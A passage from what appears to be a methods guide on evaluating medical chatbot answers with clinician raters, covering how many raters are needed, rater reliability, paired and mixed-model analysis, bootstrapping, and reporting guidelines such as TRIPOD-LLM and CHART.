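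With three raters, taking the strictest mark would lower the reported accuracy further, to 58%. Discussion works best when one rater has missed a fact that the other can point out, but it's hard to tell afterwards whether the raters settled their disagreement by evidence or by seniority.

A third rater who works alone is the best choice for this study and would read only about 72 of the 400 answers. Discussion is still useful during training, when the raters' marks don't need to be independent.

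The Parkinson's study also used a third specialist, who settled the scores for the 209 or so answers on which the first two disagreed. Before that, the first two had given the same accuracy score to 88.4% of answers and never differed by more than one point, with a weighted kappa of 0.78. Xie and colleagues used only the final scores in their main analysis, so it did not account for the disagreement.

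The third rater should mark a random sample of the answers on which the first two agreed, as well as the disputed ones, because the first two may both have missed the same error. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* included a similar check, in which another blinded specialist re-marked 25 answers and agreed with the settled scores on 24.

### How many raters are enough

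Averaging several raters' marks reduces their individual errors. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater's marks, the reliability of the mean of $n$ raters is

$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Reliability here means the intraclass correlation described earlier.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides a realistic value for $r$. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers (clinical notes and replies to patients' questions), and the paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between them. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), reports the same value. With $r = 0.43$, the formula gives 0.69 for three raters and 0.79 for five.

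But the preprint's methods section shows that 0.43 is already the reliability of the mean of two clinicians, so it is the wrong number to put into the formula. Working backwards from it gives a reliability of about 0.27 for one clinician.

| Raters | Reliability if one rater's is 0.27 | If 0.43 | If 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
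| 5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

A study would need 11 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, not the 6 calculated from the misread figure. This estimate is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 0.43 runs from about 0.30 to 0.59, which corresponds to 6 to 20 raters. The researchers had also put each clinician's marks on a common scale, which removes differences in how strictly they graded, so agreement on the original marks could be lower.

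The last column comes from *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, in which five dermatologists each marked 230 answers about shingles. The reliability of a single dermatologist's marks ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the quality measure. Because the gap between 0.27 and 0.83 is so large, researchers should estimate $r$ from their own practice answers. If the task resembles the one in *MedHELM*, two raters are too few to judge individual answers. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a single physician had a kappa of only 0.67 with the majority of a panel of seven, even on the narrower task of deciding whether a clinical summary contained particular facts.

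### More raters or more questions

Comparing two models does not require a reliable mark for every answer, because random errors also average out over questions. For $Q$ questions, $R$ raters in total and $n$ marks per answer, the variance of the measured gap between two models is roughly

$$\frac{v_Q}{Q} + \frac{v_R}{R} + \frac{v_e}{nQ}$$

Here $v_Q$ is how much the real gap varies from question to question, $v_R$ is how much raters differ in favouring one model, and $v_e$ is the remaining disagreement between raters. More questions reduce the first and last terms, and more raters reduce the middle one.

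The table assumes yes-or-no marks with $v_Q = 0.10$, $v_R = 0.0009$ and $v_e = 0.20$. The first two values are guesses. The value for $v_e$ is close to what the 22.5% disagreement rate that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed would imply.

| Questions | Raters | Marks per answer | Total marks | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 400 | ±9.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 1,200 | ±6.6 |
| 200 | 6 | 2 or 6 | 1,200 | ±6.4 |
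| 200 | 6 | 6 | 2,400 | ±5.6 |
| 600 | 6 | 1 | 1,200 | ±5.0 |

The third row shows the proposed study, which would triple the number of questions and have most answers marked only once. This would give a more precise comparison for the same amount of work. Some answers would still need several marks so that disagreement between raters could be measured. Adding questions helps less when there are few raters. With only one rater, the study's margin of error could never fall below 5.9 points, however many questions it used, because that rater may favour one of the models.

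Asking the same question several times is usually less useful than adding new questions. When Xie and colleagues repeated 10 questions three times with each of the nine models, the clinical conclusion changed in only 3 of 90 cases.

The formula leaves out any bias that all raters share. If every rater gives model B 5 extra points for its confident style, averaging over sixty raters instead of six will not remove them. Recruiting raters from different hospitals and specialties or checking disputed facts against a guideline may help.

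Researchers can also test for some shared biases. In the Parkinson's study, longer answers got higher ratings for reasoning and overall quality, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the question. They did not get higher ratings for accuracy, which is some evidence that the specialists weren't mistaking length for correctness.

### Analysing the marks

Both models answer the same questions, so the analysis should compare them question by question. Suppose the final verdicts are as follows:

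| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 125 | 25 |
| A wrong | 15 | 35 |

Model A scores 75% and model B 70% on the same 200 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point gap is 8.7 points. The paired calculation, which depends mainly on the 40 questions that only one model got right, gives a margin of 6.2 points. This is still larger than the gap, so the true difference could be zero. Even a careful study of this size may not distinguish two models that differ by 5 points.

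Pairing also helped in the Parkinson's study, where Xie and colleagues compared three leading models with lighter versions from the same developers. Judging from the published intervals, pairing by question narrowed the margins of error on the accuracy gaps by about 19% to 24%, as much as adding 50% to 70% more questions would. Only Qwen3.6-plus was significantly more accurate than its lighter version, by 0.165 points on the 5-point scale.

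Final verdicts leave out how much the raters disagreed. A mixed model, a regression that separates several sources of variation, can use every original mark instead:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_m + u_q + w_{qm} + s_r + t_{rm}$$

$P$ is the probability that rater $r$ passes model $m$'s answer to question $q$. The terms are the model's overall accuracy ($\beta_m$), how easy the question is ($u_q$), how much better or worse this answer is than the other terms predict ($w_{qm}$), the rater's leniency ($s_r$) and any tendency of the rater to favour this model ($t_{rm}$). Of these, only $w_{qm}$ is missing from the analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas.

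The researchers should convert the result from log-odds to percentage points. They should also report the gap between A and B for each rater, because six raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters differ in favouring a model. Readers can then see whether, for example, a 5-point overall lead for A is due to only one rater.

The intervals must also account for several raters marking the same answer. If three raters gave identical marks to every answer in the example, counting their marks as separate evidence would shrink the margin of error from 6.2 points to 3.6 and make A's lead look statistically significant, even though the extra marks add no information about the models. One solution is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a new sample of questions, keeps all the marks for each question together, and recalculates the gap between the models. Xie and colleagues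 drew 5,000 such samples. Their intervals reflect the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of specialists.

Finally, the researchers repeat the comparison with cut-offs of 2 and 4 and publish the number of answers at each score. The result at 3 remains the main one because they chose that cut-off in advance. If A leads at 3 but B leads at 4, A has more acceptable answers and B has more perfect ones. If a model grader marks further questions, the researchers need to correct the resulting scores for the grader's errors.

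### What reporting guidelines ask for

QUEST mainly gives advice on how to run an evaluation. It recommends that researchers blind their raters, describe the blinding, train the raters and measure their agreement. For clinical uses, it suggests at least 130 answers and six raters, and for medical education, 100 answers and four raters. The numbers of answers come from the 75th percentile of sample sizes in earlier studies, so they reflect what researchers usually do, not how much precision a study needs.

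Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to report the raters' qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed. For data labelled by people, researchers should also report the number of labellers and the share of the data labelled by more than one person. The checklist has no item on blinding. Its item on justifying thresholds covers only classification and forecasting, so researchers grading free-text answers could follow the checklist without explaining why they chose a cut-off of 4 instead of 5.

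CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it with 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and journal editors (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). It requires authors to define the standard they judge answers against, describe how they evaluated performance, and report the sample size and study protocol.

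Many studies leave out this information. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* reviewed 24 studies, of which only 6 clearly reported full blinding and 4 reported partial blinding. The other 14 either didn't blind raters to the source or didn't mention blinding. Ten studies gave a statistic for agreement between raters, 5 described only a process such as discussion, and 9 reported neither. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that they often omitted details of their data and prompts.

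These reviews don't show whether the guidelines work, because many of the studies came out before TRIPOD-LLM and CHART were published in 2025. A fair test would compare similar studies from before and after. Huo and colleagues' review of 137 chatbot studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release could serve as a baseline. Fewer than 40% of those studies reported key details such as the date of the queries.
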